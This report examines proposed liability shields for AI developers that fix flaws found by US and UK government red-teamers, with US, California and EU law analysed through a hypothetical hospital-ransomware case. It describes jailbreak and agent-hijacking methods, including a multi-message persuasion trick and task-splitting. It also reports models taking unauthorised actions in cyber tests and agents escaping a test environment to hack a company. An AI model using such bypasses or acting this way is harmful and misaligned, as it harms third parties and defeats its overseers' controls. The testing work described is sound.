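# Liability shields for AI developers that fix flaws found by government red-teamers

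## What do government red-teamers do, and what is the proposed shield?

Government specialists in the United States and Britain now attack new AI models, often before public release, and tell the developers what flaws they find. This testing is called red-teaming, and the developers agree to it. Under the proposed liability shield, a developer that let the testers in and acted in good faith on their findings would get some protection in court if its model later contributed to harm. Similar ideas appear in existing laws, bills and lobbying papers, but as of December 2026 no known law or bill sets out the shield in this form.

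In this report, *government red-teaming* means testing in which a government body, or testers working for it, attacks an AI model or its developer's systems to find flaws. The practice comes from computer security, where a company hires people to break into its own network and then fixes the flaws they used. *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for AI systems, defines red-teaming slightly more narrowly, as structured testing that looks for flaws in an AI system before deployment. Government testers also test products already on the market.

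In a hypothetical case, government testers get a new model three weeks before its release. When one tester asks it outright to help break into a hospital's computers, it refuses. Another tester poses as a security contractor for the hospital and, over a dozen messages, persuades the model to write code that would lock staff out of patient records. The testers report this to the developer, which trains the model to refuse such requests, adds a filter to detect them, and releases the model on schedule. Four months later, a criminal discovers that the model will still write the code if he splits the task into small, harmless-looking requests and never mentions a hospital. He locks a hospital's patient records and demands money. The hospital, which has had to turn ambulances away, sues the developer.

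The model's ability to write that code is a *dangerous capability*, something harmful that a model can do, whether or not anything blocks it. The refusal training and the filter are *safeguards*, measures that stop people from using a model for harm. Checks on who may open an account are safeguards too. The contractor story worked because of a *vulnerability*, a weakness that lets someone defeat a model's safeguards or take control of a system built on it. The testers sent the developer a *finding*, meaning a flaw or danger that government testers report to the company responsible.

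The developer in this story fixed a vulnerability but left the dangerous capability in the model. The developer may have had decent reasons, because removing the skill that lets a model write an attack on a hospital network would also make the model worse at helping the hospital's staff test that network. But as long as the capability is there, the product's safety depends on nobody finding another way past the safeguards, and the criminal found one. Much of the argument about the shield is about how the law should treat a developer in that position.

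### How a government test runs

Two bodies do most of the publicly described red-teaming. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. It seems to have been renamed again, since *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has six to eight times as much funding, depending on whether one counts a loan that supplements CAISI's $10 million a year.

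CAISI tests models under agreements with their developers. It has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, and on 5 May 2026 it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements then covered all five major American developers of frontier models (the most capable ones), according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. They allow testing both before and after release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Both the testing and the fixes are voluntary, and the announcement lists "driving voluntary product improvements" among the aims, along with sharing information and giving the government a clear view of what AI can do.

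The developer then gives the testers access to the model, often, according to NIST, in a version with the safeguards reduced or removed. With the safeguards on, the testers can learn whether the contractor story works, but if the model refuses, they would miss any dangerous capability it still has. Removing the safeguards lets them check whether the code works, and so how much damage to expect if some other story gets through. The agreements also provide for work in classified settings, and staff from other parts of the government may join in, since some of the relevant knowledge, about weapons for instance, is secret.

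The testers then attack the model itself or the product around it. They usually attack the model with a *jailbreak*, a way of phrasing or staging a request so that the model does what its safeguards should prevent. They most want to find a *universal* jailbreak, a single method that works across many harmful requests. Attacks on the product target things such as the websites the model can open, the accounts it can use and the software that connects them, and this work is much like ordinary computer-security testing. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) employs specialists in attacking machine-learning systems for this purpose. It says the work helps governments understand the risks better and helps developers make their systems more secure.

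The red-teamers send their report to the developer privately. Secrecy makes sense while a flaw is unfixed, because a published description would show others how to exploit it. In the United States, secrecy now continues well after a flaw is fixed. In June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, as Transformer reported in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, and the reports were still not public in November. People outside the government and the company therefore learn of most findings, if at all, from the developer's system card, a document published with a new model that describes how the model behaved in testing.

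The developer then decides how to respond. It can repair software, retrain the model or tighten a filter, and ask the testers to try again. It can also delay the release, or decide that the risk is small and do nothing.

### ChatGPT Agent, 2025

The best-documented example is CAISI's testing of ChatGPT Agent, which shows the process at close to its best. ChatGPT Agent is an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on websites and other computer systems for its user, including sites where the user has logged in. Early access let the CAISI team learn how the system fitted together, and in July 2025 they attacked the released version. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives the fullest account of what followed.

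CAISI's team found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. The team first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but later combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, in which an attacker makes an AI agent follow the attacker instead of the user by planting instructions in material the agent reads. The combination got past several of OpenAI's AI-based protections and succeeded about half the time. OpenAI wrote that, under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have remotely controlled the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on other websites where the user had logged in. The testers had used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws. They reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

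Nearly all of this detail comes from the company whose product had the flaws. CAISI's own three-paragraph statement, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), confirms that CAISI worked with both companies to identify security problems, mentions "concrete security improvements" that resulted, and directs readers to the companies' blog posts for the rest. The government therefore confirmed the account in general terms but did not itself publish the success rate or the repair time. By OpenAI's account, the flaws were in a product that people were already using, so users were exposed for some period, however short, even though early access had given the testers a head start.

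UK AISI's part of the work went more slowly and is more instructive for the hospital case. From May 2025, its team attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave the team prototypes of non-public safeguards, "helpful-only" versions of the models with certain guardrails removed, and its internal policy guidance on biological misuse. It also let the testers read the written reasoning of the AI monitors that watch for dangerous use, and it switched off some protections, including its system for banning accounts, so that they could examine one layer at a time. OpenAI added that some of the failures would be much harder for a malicious user to find, which is fair because real attackers have none of these advantages.

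The two teams met roughly weekly through the summer. UK AISI attacked the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the teams repeated the cycle. UK AISI filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to engineering fixes, others to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and others to further training of the classifiers that separate dangerous content from harmless content. In several cases, the product's configuration let harmful material go in or come out without triggering any moderation. OpenAI did not say how many reports led to a complete fix.

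By the end, UK AISI judged the safeguards substantially stronger. Finding a universal jailbreak that beat the whole system now took sophisticated techniques, and anyone developing one would set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably notice and ban the account. This result differs from the one-day repair because a programmer can check that a software hole is closed, while testers trying to jailbreak a model can only report that it has become harder. The hospital's attacker got through a gap of this second kind, after what may well have been an honest repair.

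Government testers have kept finding problems in newer models. The 2026 system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list multiple vulnerabilities that UK AISI found. In the institute's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations after testers gave them internet access and turned off key cyber safeguards.

### What obliges a developer to act

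OpenAI fixed the two flaws voluntarily. Neither the frontier companies nor the rest of the federal government has a legal duty to listen to CAISI, as Transformer pointed out in July 2026. UK AISI also lacks direct regulatory powers, though it seems to have more influence inside its own government.

Computer security has partly solved the same problem through custom and contracts. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), a paper comparing AI and cybersecurity red-teaming, describes a culture in which testers and the host organisation agree beforehand on what the testers may do, how to disclose flaws, and deadlines for fixing and publishing them. According to the paper, AI red teams often have no explicit arrangement of this kind. The agreements with CAISI may include some of these terms, but the public descriptions mention no deadline for fixing a flaw and no penalty for ignoring a report.

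Publicity instead gives developers some incentive to fix vulnerabilities, since a developer that has to describe one in its system card would much rather report having fixed it. But the developer writes the card, and CAISI's reports aren't public, so readers have no American document to check it against.

The government also has harsher tools. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, ordering the company to suspend access for every foreign national, including those inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone (Hoefer, 2026, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*). A jailbreak reported by an Amazon researcher prompted the order, after Amazon's chief executive passed the report to officials (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's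 Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Two weeks later the Commerce Secretary restored access for a list of trusted organisations, saying that appropriate safeguards were now in place.

The government and Anthropic disagree about the episode. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the reported weakness (Lawrence 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic called it a narrow misunderstanding and said that other models on the market would do the same things. At least one security researcher who saw the work thought it was defensive research, not a jailbreak. Either way, the government can act severely against a developer over a vulnerability, but it has no ordinary, predictable rule connecting its own testers' findings to a developer's duties. CAISI appears to have tested the model days before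 it went offline, and Transformer concluded that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision.

### Access under the June 2026 order and the August framework

Ten days before the export controls, President Trump signed an order that might have supplied such a rule. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give it to the government for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose these organisations, which get the model early partly so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

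Whether a model is covered depends only on its hacking ability. The agencies are to build a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. Writing the code for attacking the hospital would fall within this test. Helping with a biological weapon, which CAISI examines under its own agreements, would not by itself make a model "covered".

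While the government holds the model, it must respect "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, and on how officials use and disclose what they receive. The order leaves the framework to define those requirements. It also bars reading the section as authorising any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. An earlier draft provided for 90 days of access, which was cut to 30 after industry lobbying, as CyberScoop reported in *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. David Sacks, the investor and former White House adviser who had argued for the change, was pleased that companies could now complete the review alongside their other preparations without delaying a release. He had checked that the 30 days were calendar days, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity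 directives*.

The order's omissions are its most important feature for the shield. It does not require developers to fix what the testers find, penalize them for declining, or give legal protection to those that do fix things. A closing clause states that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. A company deciding whether to take part therefore weighs some goodwill in Washington and a free inspection by capable attackers against whatever legal trouble a written finding might bring later.

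The White House announced on 3 August 2026 that its voluntary AI testing framework was final, but it did not release the document or the testing metrics, or give a date for companies to start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The next day OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others agreed to the framework at the White House. Most of what outsiders know about its contents comes from unnamed people who spoke to journalists. Nolan (2026) gathers the main points in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*.

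The framework reportedly covers closed models (those the developer keeps on its own servers) that are state of the art and pose a national-security risk. One person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that nobody had clearly defined the last two conditions. Developers may submit a model for up to 30 days, as near to launch-ready as possible, and officials from across the administration will review it, rather than a single agency. The model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and the company's own staff may have only limited access during the review.

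If the government sees only nearly finished models, its testers will report problems when deep changes are hardest to make and a quick filter is most tempting. The developer in the hospital case, with three weeks to go, chose such a filter. The framework also appears to exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers cannot repair copies already on other people's machines, so for these models a finding is most useful before release.

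Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that wants enforceable rules, objected that a rulebook known only to the companies does not work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, on the opposite side of the regulation debate, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Outsiders cannot read the text, so they cannot rule out that it covers repairs or liability, but none of the reported details suggests that it does.

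### The proposed shield

Under the proposed shield, a developer would give government testers real access to its model and make an honest effort to fix or contain the flaws they find. In return, if someone later suffered harm connected with the model, the law would treat the developer more leniently than a company that had kept the testers out or ignored their report. In the hospital's case, the developer would point to the new training and the filter and ask the court to take them into account. The shield would affect only how much of the hospital's loss the developer may have to bear, not the attacker's guilt.

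A *liability shield* is any legal rule that reduces what injured people can sue a developer for, or what a regulator can penalise. The proposal is a *safe harbour*, a shield that applies only if the developer meets stated conditions. The hospital's lawsuit is a *civil claim*, a suit for compensation by an injured person or business, as distinct from a regulator's penalty. It would probably allege *negligence*, a failure to take reasonable care that makes the careless party liable for the resulting harm. A shield could be an *immunity*, which would bar the claim altogether, or an *affirmative defence*, which would defeat it only if the developer proved that it had met the conditions. It could also be an *evidence bar*, which would let the suit go ahead but keep the testers' report from being used against the developer.

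Nobody appears to have proposed the shield in exactly this form. The closest proposal came from OpenAI in March 2025, when the White House was asking for ideas for its AI Action Plan. OpenAI's submission (Lehane, 2025) suggested a "purely voluntary" partnership between AI companies and the federal government, with testing on the secure premises of federal agencies. Companies that joined would get "liability protections", including preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models, meaning that federal law would displace those rules. Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could do this. In an interview reported by Insurance Journal (2025), he said companies would receive protection in return for working with what was then the AI Safety Institute to review their models.

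The text of Lehane's version does not require companies to fix flaws to keep their protection. A company could take part, receive a finding about hospital networks, ignore it and still be protected. It is also unclear how far the protection would have helped against a negligence suit by the hospital, because the only protection he spelled out was relief from state regulations such as California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models.

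The missing condition, a duty to correct flaws, appears in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper about independent audits of AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* outlines protections for a company that discovers a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and corrects it. Such a company could get reduced penalties or immunity, with exceptions for serious or bad-faith cases. This closely resembles the proposed shield, but with auditors instead of government red-teamers. Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, has pressed American states to offer legal protection to developers that submit to private testing panels, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). The proposed shield roughly combines Lehane's government testers with the auditing paper's duty to correct.

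OpenAI's blueprint for federal law, published on the same day as Trump's order, would make CAISI's evaluation before release mandatory, though CAISI could not block a release and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. On liability for severe harms, the company now accepts that there should be "no blanket safe harbor". In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line analysis of the blueprint, Khan (2026) noted that it states this as a single principle and leaves others to turn it into a usable standard. The word "blanket" rules out protection for everyone who takes part, but leaves room for a narrower protection that a company would earn by what it did with the findings.

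### The other safe harbour

Searches for "safe harbour" and "red-teaming" mostly turn up a different proposal that is easy to confuse with this one. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argued that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who expose flaws in their systems, and proposed a safe harbour for researchers who work in good faith. Many companies' terms of use forbid things that testers have to do, such as trying to extract dangerous instructions, and *From Firewalls to Frontiers* found that leading developers' usage policies often give no protection to good-faith security research.

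The company grants that protection to the tester, whereas the law would grant the developer shield to the company, and people harmed by the model would lose some legal recourse. An academic who finds the contractor trick using her own account may keep quiet for fear of losing the account or hearing from the company's lawyers. CAISI's testers have no such fear, because the developer invited them in. In their case, the developer is the one that might hesitate, since it may not want to have a document describing how its model can help shut down a hospital.

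## How can a government finding increase a developer's legal risk?

A government finding increases a developer's legal risk mainly by proving that the developer knew about a danger and when it learned of it. People who sue over a dangerous product often struggle to prove this because the evidence is in the company's files and its employees' memories. A report from CAISI or UK AISI provides that evidence in one dated document, written by specialists with no stake in the lawsuit. How much this helps the person suing depends on the kind of claim. American states differ in the details but share the main principles.

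### The hospital's claim, with and without the report

To win a negligence claim, the hospital must prove that the developer owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm is a kind that courts compensate.

The developer would probably begin by denying that it owed the hospital any duty. The hospital was never its customer, and American courts do not usually hold one party responsible for another's crime unless some special relationship links them. OpenAI made a similar argument in suits over a mass shooting in Canada, telling a federal court in California that it does not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities of a patient's credible threats, according to Field (2026), in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*. But courts also expect people whose own conduct creates a risk to take reasonable care over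 it, and whether they find a duty often depends on whether the harm was foreseeable. The government's report makes it harder for the developer to say that nobody expected its model to disable a hospital, because the developer has had a description of almost exactly that for four months.

To decide whether a developer breached its duty of care, courts compare its conduct with that of a reasonable company. Judge Learned Hand expressed this test as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947): a defendant is careless if B < P × L, where B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of the harm and L its size. As an invented example, suppose an attack like this one costs $20 million, and checking the identity of everyone who asks for help attacking a network would cost the developer $500,000. If a reasonable company would put the chance of an attack at one in a thousand, the expected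 loss is $20,000, and skipping the check is defensible. Once a tester has gotten the model to write the code in a dozen messages, a reasonable estimate might rise to one in twenty, even though the actual danger hasn't changed. The expected loss is then $1 million, and skipping the check looks careless.

The developer responded to the report, so the two sides would argue about whether retraining and one filter were enough. Much would depend on what the developer had notice of. If the report covered only the contractor story, the developer can say that it knew about a vulnerability and fixed it. If the testers also ran the model with its safeguards off and confirmed that the code worked, the developer also knew about the dangerous capability, left it in place and kept its release date. More thorough testing is better for the public, but it can increase the developer's legal risk.

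The report does less to prove causation. The developer would argue that the criminal could have used another company's model or written the code himself, and a finding rarely settles that. The report helps the plaintiff more if the developer argues that the crime broke the causal chain between its carelessness and the harm. A stranger's crime often does break that chain, but not when the risk of that very crime is what made the conduct careless. Here, the testers had simulated that crime beforehand. Many states do not allow negligence claims for purely financial loss, and the report doesn't change that. A patient who suffered because an ambulance had to go elsewhere might have a stronger claim than the hospital.

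### Recklessness, punishment and defective design

Knowledge matters more as the accusation gets more serious. A company is negligent if it fails to take care over something it should have noticed, and reckless if it goes ahead despite knowing of a serious risk or knowing facts that make the risk obvious. Without the report, the hospital would have little evidence that anyone at the company had thought about attacks on hospitals, and could probably allege only negligence.

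Proof of what the company knew can also lead to *punitive damages*, which a court adds to compensation to punish the defendant. In California the plaintiff must show malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than usual. Malice includes a wilful and conscious disregard for other people's safety. Against a company, the plaintiff must also show that an officer, director or managing agent took part or approved. Punitive damages are therefore unlikely if an engineer repaired the flaw and no executive heard of it, but they are a real possibility if an executive read that the model could shut down a hospital and put the release date first. California does not let companies insure against punitive damages.

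The famous American precedent is the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could rupture when another vehicle hit it from behind. Ford's engineers had seen this in crash tests, and its managers had decided against cheap fixes. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company*, a jury that had heard about the tests awarded $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut this to $3.5 million, and an appeal court upheld the reduced award in 1981. The developer in the hospital case would be in a much better position than Ford because it tried to repair the flaw, but a developer that filed the report away and did nothing would not have that advantage.

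The hospital might also claim that the model had a *design defect*. In principle this claim does not depend on what the maker knew, but in many states the court asks whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The report shows that the risk was foreseeable, and if the testers recommended a stronger safeguard, it may describe the alternative design too. Makers can also be liable for failing to warn of dangers they knew about or could have known about. The secrecy of government testing makes a warning awkward, but the developer could tell customers about the capability without describing the trick.

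### How the report could reach a court or a regulator

The hospital could get the report without a leak through discovery, the stage of an American civil case when each side must hand over relevant documents that the other requests. The report would be in the developer's files. The developer can ask for a protective order, which stops the hospital's lawyers from publishing the document but not from using it in the case. It could also claim that the report is privileged, as lawyers' confidential advice is, but government testers do not work for the developer's lawyers. Companies can lose this argument even when they hire the investigators through a law firm. After a data breach at the bank Capital One in 2019, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security firm's report on the breach.

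The hospital would then have to get the report admitted as evidence. The hearsay rule generally keeps out out-of-court statements offered to prove that they are true. The hospital can avoid the rule by using the report only to prove that the developer had received it, which is often all the hospital needs. Federal courts also make an exception for factual findings from a legally authorised investigation, so the report might count as proof of the flaw itself.

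People who have not sued could request CAISI's records under the Freedom of Information Act, but they would probably get little, because the act exempts classified records and confidential business information. British law has similar exemptions that would cover UK AISI's files.

State attorneys general have a stronger tool, because they can subpoena documents before deciding whether to sue. ITWeb reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in an investigation of incidents involving its models. Bonta said that developers must keep their models from carrying out or enabling cyberattacks, even during testing.

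Findings can also reach other agencies, whose staff join some CAISI tests. Officials could act on a finding as quickly as they did on Amazon's report in June, when they imposed the export controls on Anthropic. On 9 October, a new White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force warned developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. It did not specify the consequences for developers that failed to do so (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

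### Why Rule 407 gives little help

In the United States, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence gives some protection to companies that fix a product after an accident. If the repair would have made the earlier injury less likely, the plaintiff cannot use it to prove fault, a defect or the need for a warning. The plaintiff can still use it for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness or, if the company disputes the point, proving that the precaution was feasible. The rule exists so that companies don't put off repairs for fear of seeming to admit fault.

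The developer's retraining and filter get no such protection, because they came four months before the attack. The rule used to cover measures taken after an "event", and *A Proposal to Amend Rule 407*, a law-review article, describes the uncertainty over what counted as one. A 1997 amendment settled the matter. The advisory committee's note, reproduced in Justia's *Rule 407*, explains that the rule does not exclude measures taken before the injury, even if the company took them after designing or making the product. A judge can still exclude such evidence if it is irrelevant or unfairly prejudicial, according to *Timing of Remedial Measures* (2018), a textbook chapter. Government red-teaming is meant to find flaws before anyone gets hurt, so the rule does not protect most of the repairs it prompts.

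If the developer added another filter after the attack to catch requests split into harmless-looking pieces, Rule 407 would cover that filter in the hospital's suit. If a criminal then got past the new filter and attacked a clinic, the rule would not cover that filter in the clinic's suit, because the developer added it before the clinic was injured. The rule also protects only repairs. Federal appeals courts have held that it does not cover tests or reports on what went wrong, so it would not keep the government's finding out of either suit.

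Many of the current suits against AI developers are in state courts, which have their own rules of evidence. California's rule on repairs is close to the federal one, but the state's supreme court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that it does not apply to strict product liability claims, which do not require proof of carelessness. Plaintiffs in those cases can therefore cite even repairs made after the injury. A sensible lawyer would still tell the developer to fix the flaw, since a jury will think much worse of a company that knew and did nothing. But fixing the flaw does not keep the government's report out of court, so a shield that did would be a new protection.

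### Lawsuits that already use safety tests and warnings

Plaintiffs have begun to use developers' own safety work against them, although the cases below rely on company documents and statements, not government findings. The allegations in these cases are not rulings that a developer is liable.

The clearest example is the suit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. That August, OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5 with new results for GPT-4o, the older model Adam had used. GPT-4o scored 100% for handling requests about self-harm in single-prompt tests, but 73.5% in longer conversations, which are closer to how people use the product. In their *First Amended Complaint*, the parents argue that OpenAI concealed the danger by relying on the unrealistic single-prompt test. They also quote a blog post from the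 day they first sued, in which OpenAI acknowledged that safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

OpenAI improved its test and published the worse score, and a lawsuit cited that score within eleven weeks. The family's lawyers also found that OpenAI had loosened its rules on conversations about self-harm. They wrote in a news alert, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), that this evidence changed their theory from "reckless indifference to intentional misconduct".

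A suit that a woman filed as Jane Doe in April 2026 more closely resembles the case of a developer that ignores a finding. According to her complaint, which appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026), OpenAI's automated safety system flagged her ex-boyfriend's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and shut it down. A staff member reviewed the account the next day and restored it. She says he then used ChatGPT to harass her. Her lawyers allege that OpenAI detected the danger and overruled the warning, so they do not have to show that it should have detected the danger.

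Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026. His *Complaint* (2026) quotes the company's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which warned that the model might give advice on committing crimes in response to unsafe requests. He treats this warning as proof that OpenAI had known of the danger for years. The complaint also uses diary entries and testimony from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and the Raines' lawyers quote testimony from a copyright case. So even if a developer settles the first suit over a finding, plaintiffs in other suits may use the report.

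On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing more capable models. They sued under California's unfair competition law, and much of their evidence consists of the companies' own warnings. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) describes two of them. OpenAI called a July incident, in which its agents escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, a "warning shot" for the world. Anthropic told the US securities regulator that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The plaintiffs also quote the heads of Anthropic and SpaceX on AI's potential to destroy civilisation, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Companies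 cannot always keep quiet about such risks, because securities law requires those that sell shares to disclose serious ones.

A chief executive's remark about the end of civilisation is weaker evidence for the hospital than it looks because, unlike a tester's report on a particular model, it gives the company no notice of a flaw it could have repaired.

### The law at the end of 2026

Courts have not settled how far AI developers are liable for what people do with their models. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) lists four open questions in the twelve ChatGPT cases that a San Francisco court has combined. One is whether a chatbot is a product, because product liability does not cover services. The court in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* treated a chatbot as a product where the claims concerned its design, but OpenAI has described ChatGPT as a "software based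 service". Two others are whether the First Amendment protects a model's output and whether the usual test for a design defect suits a language model. The last is whether developers can use Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, which the article considers highly unlikely.

Settlements can leave such questions open. Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle a suit over a teenager's suicide (JURIST, *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*, 2026). OpenAI is contesting other cases on legal grounds, and on 25 November it asked a federal court to dismiss suits over a shooting at Florida State University (Mathur-Ashton, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, 2026). The hospital's claim is closer to the shooting suits than to the suicide cases, because it also involves a criminal who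 used the model to harm someone else.

Since January 2026, California has barred developers from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though they can still dispute causation and foreseeability. The rule would not affect the hospital case, where a person directed the attack.

Federal regulators have mostly gathered information. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, ordered seven companies to explain how they measure, test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. Public Citizen (2025) urged it to follow up with enforceable guardrails. The FTC did not accuse the companies of breaking the law, but it can use the same power to demand test records. It has retreated on misuse. In December 2025 it cancelled an order against Rytr, an AI writing tool that could produce fake reviews,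 partly because it no longer considered the potential for misuse enough to condemn a tool. That reasoning would help the hospital's developer, at least until a report showed that the company knew of a particular misuse.

State attorneys general have been much more aggressive. Eight of them sued OpenAI in their own states' courts on 14 October 2026, alleging that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable users at serious risk (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). They want penalties and court orders, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). Findings are especially dangerous in these suits because the claim is about the gap between what a company told the public and the facts. If a developer advertises a model as safe while holding an unpublished report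 of a serious flaw, an attorney general can compare the advertising with the report. The developer could narrow the gap by publishing the finding in its system card, but then private plaintiffs could use it as the Raines did.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will answer some of these questions for products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's own machine or in the cloud. Free and open-source software is exempt only if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

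The rules on evidence may matter more for government findings. Much of Europe has had no equivalent of American discovery. Under the directive, a claimant who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. A judge can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proving it excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. So refusing to hand over a UK AISI report could leave a developer worse off than disclosing it.

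Companies normally have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. A finding made while the developer still controls the model makes that defence almost impossible to use, because the testers discovered the defect. The developer also cannot avoid liability for a defect caused by its failure to supply a necessary safety update. If a criminal contributed to the harm, that does not reduce what the developer owes the victim.

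The hospital could not claim under these rules, because only individuals can. They can claim for death, for physical or medically recognised psychological injury, and for some damage to private property and data. A patient harmed by the attack could sue, though it would be hard to prove that the chatbot led to an ambulance being diverted. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability, so each country's law still governs negligence claims.

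### Refusing the test is not a safe course

A developer that avoids learning about flaws because of this risk gets less protection in a negligence case than it might hope, because courts also ask what a reasonable company would have known. At least since the asbestos litigation of the 1970s, American courts have held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field, which includes what proper testing would have shown. In the hospital's case, an expert witness could repeat the contractor trick for a jury and testify that any competent tester would have found it. All five major American developers now have testing agreements with CAISI, so one that refused would have to explain why it was the exception.

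Plaintiffs already treat too little testing as a fault. The Raines and the Florida Attorney General both allege that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing for GPT-4o into a week, and that chief executive Sam Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. Florida's consumer law allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a company acts wilfully if it "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. Not knowing about a flaw offers little protection under such a rule. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to the major AI companies to demand more rigorous testing, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*.

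A cynical company can gain some legal advantage by refusing government testing. Without a report, a plaintiff such as a hospital has to pay experts to work out what a test would have found, and it would have a harder time proving recklessness or winning punitive damages. Courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but the plaintiff first has to prove that the ignorance was deliberate.

A record of testing can also help the defence. *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), from NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises on telecoms and internet policy, says that information from audits and tests helps injured people bring claims and can help companies show that they followed a defensible process. The hospital's developer could show that it invited the testers in, retrained the model and added a filter within three weeks. That would not settle whether it had done enough, but it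 would make conscious disregard very hard to prove. Its defence would be stronger still if it had asked the testers to try again and kept their reply.

The government's report may also add less to the risk than it seems. Frontier developers test their own models, and their internal results prove just as well that they knew of a flaw. The Raines needed only a published system card to make this argument. A government finding is harder to dismiss because the government has no commercial interest in the product, but a developer with its own red team already has files that a plaintiff would want.

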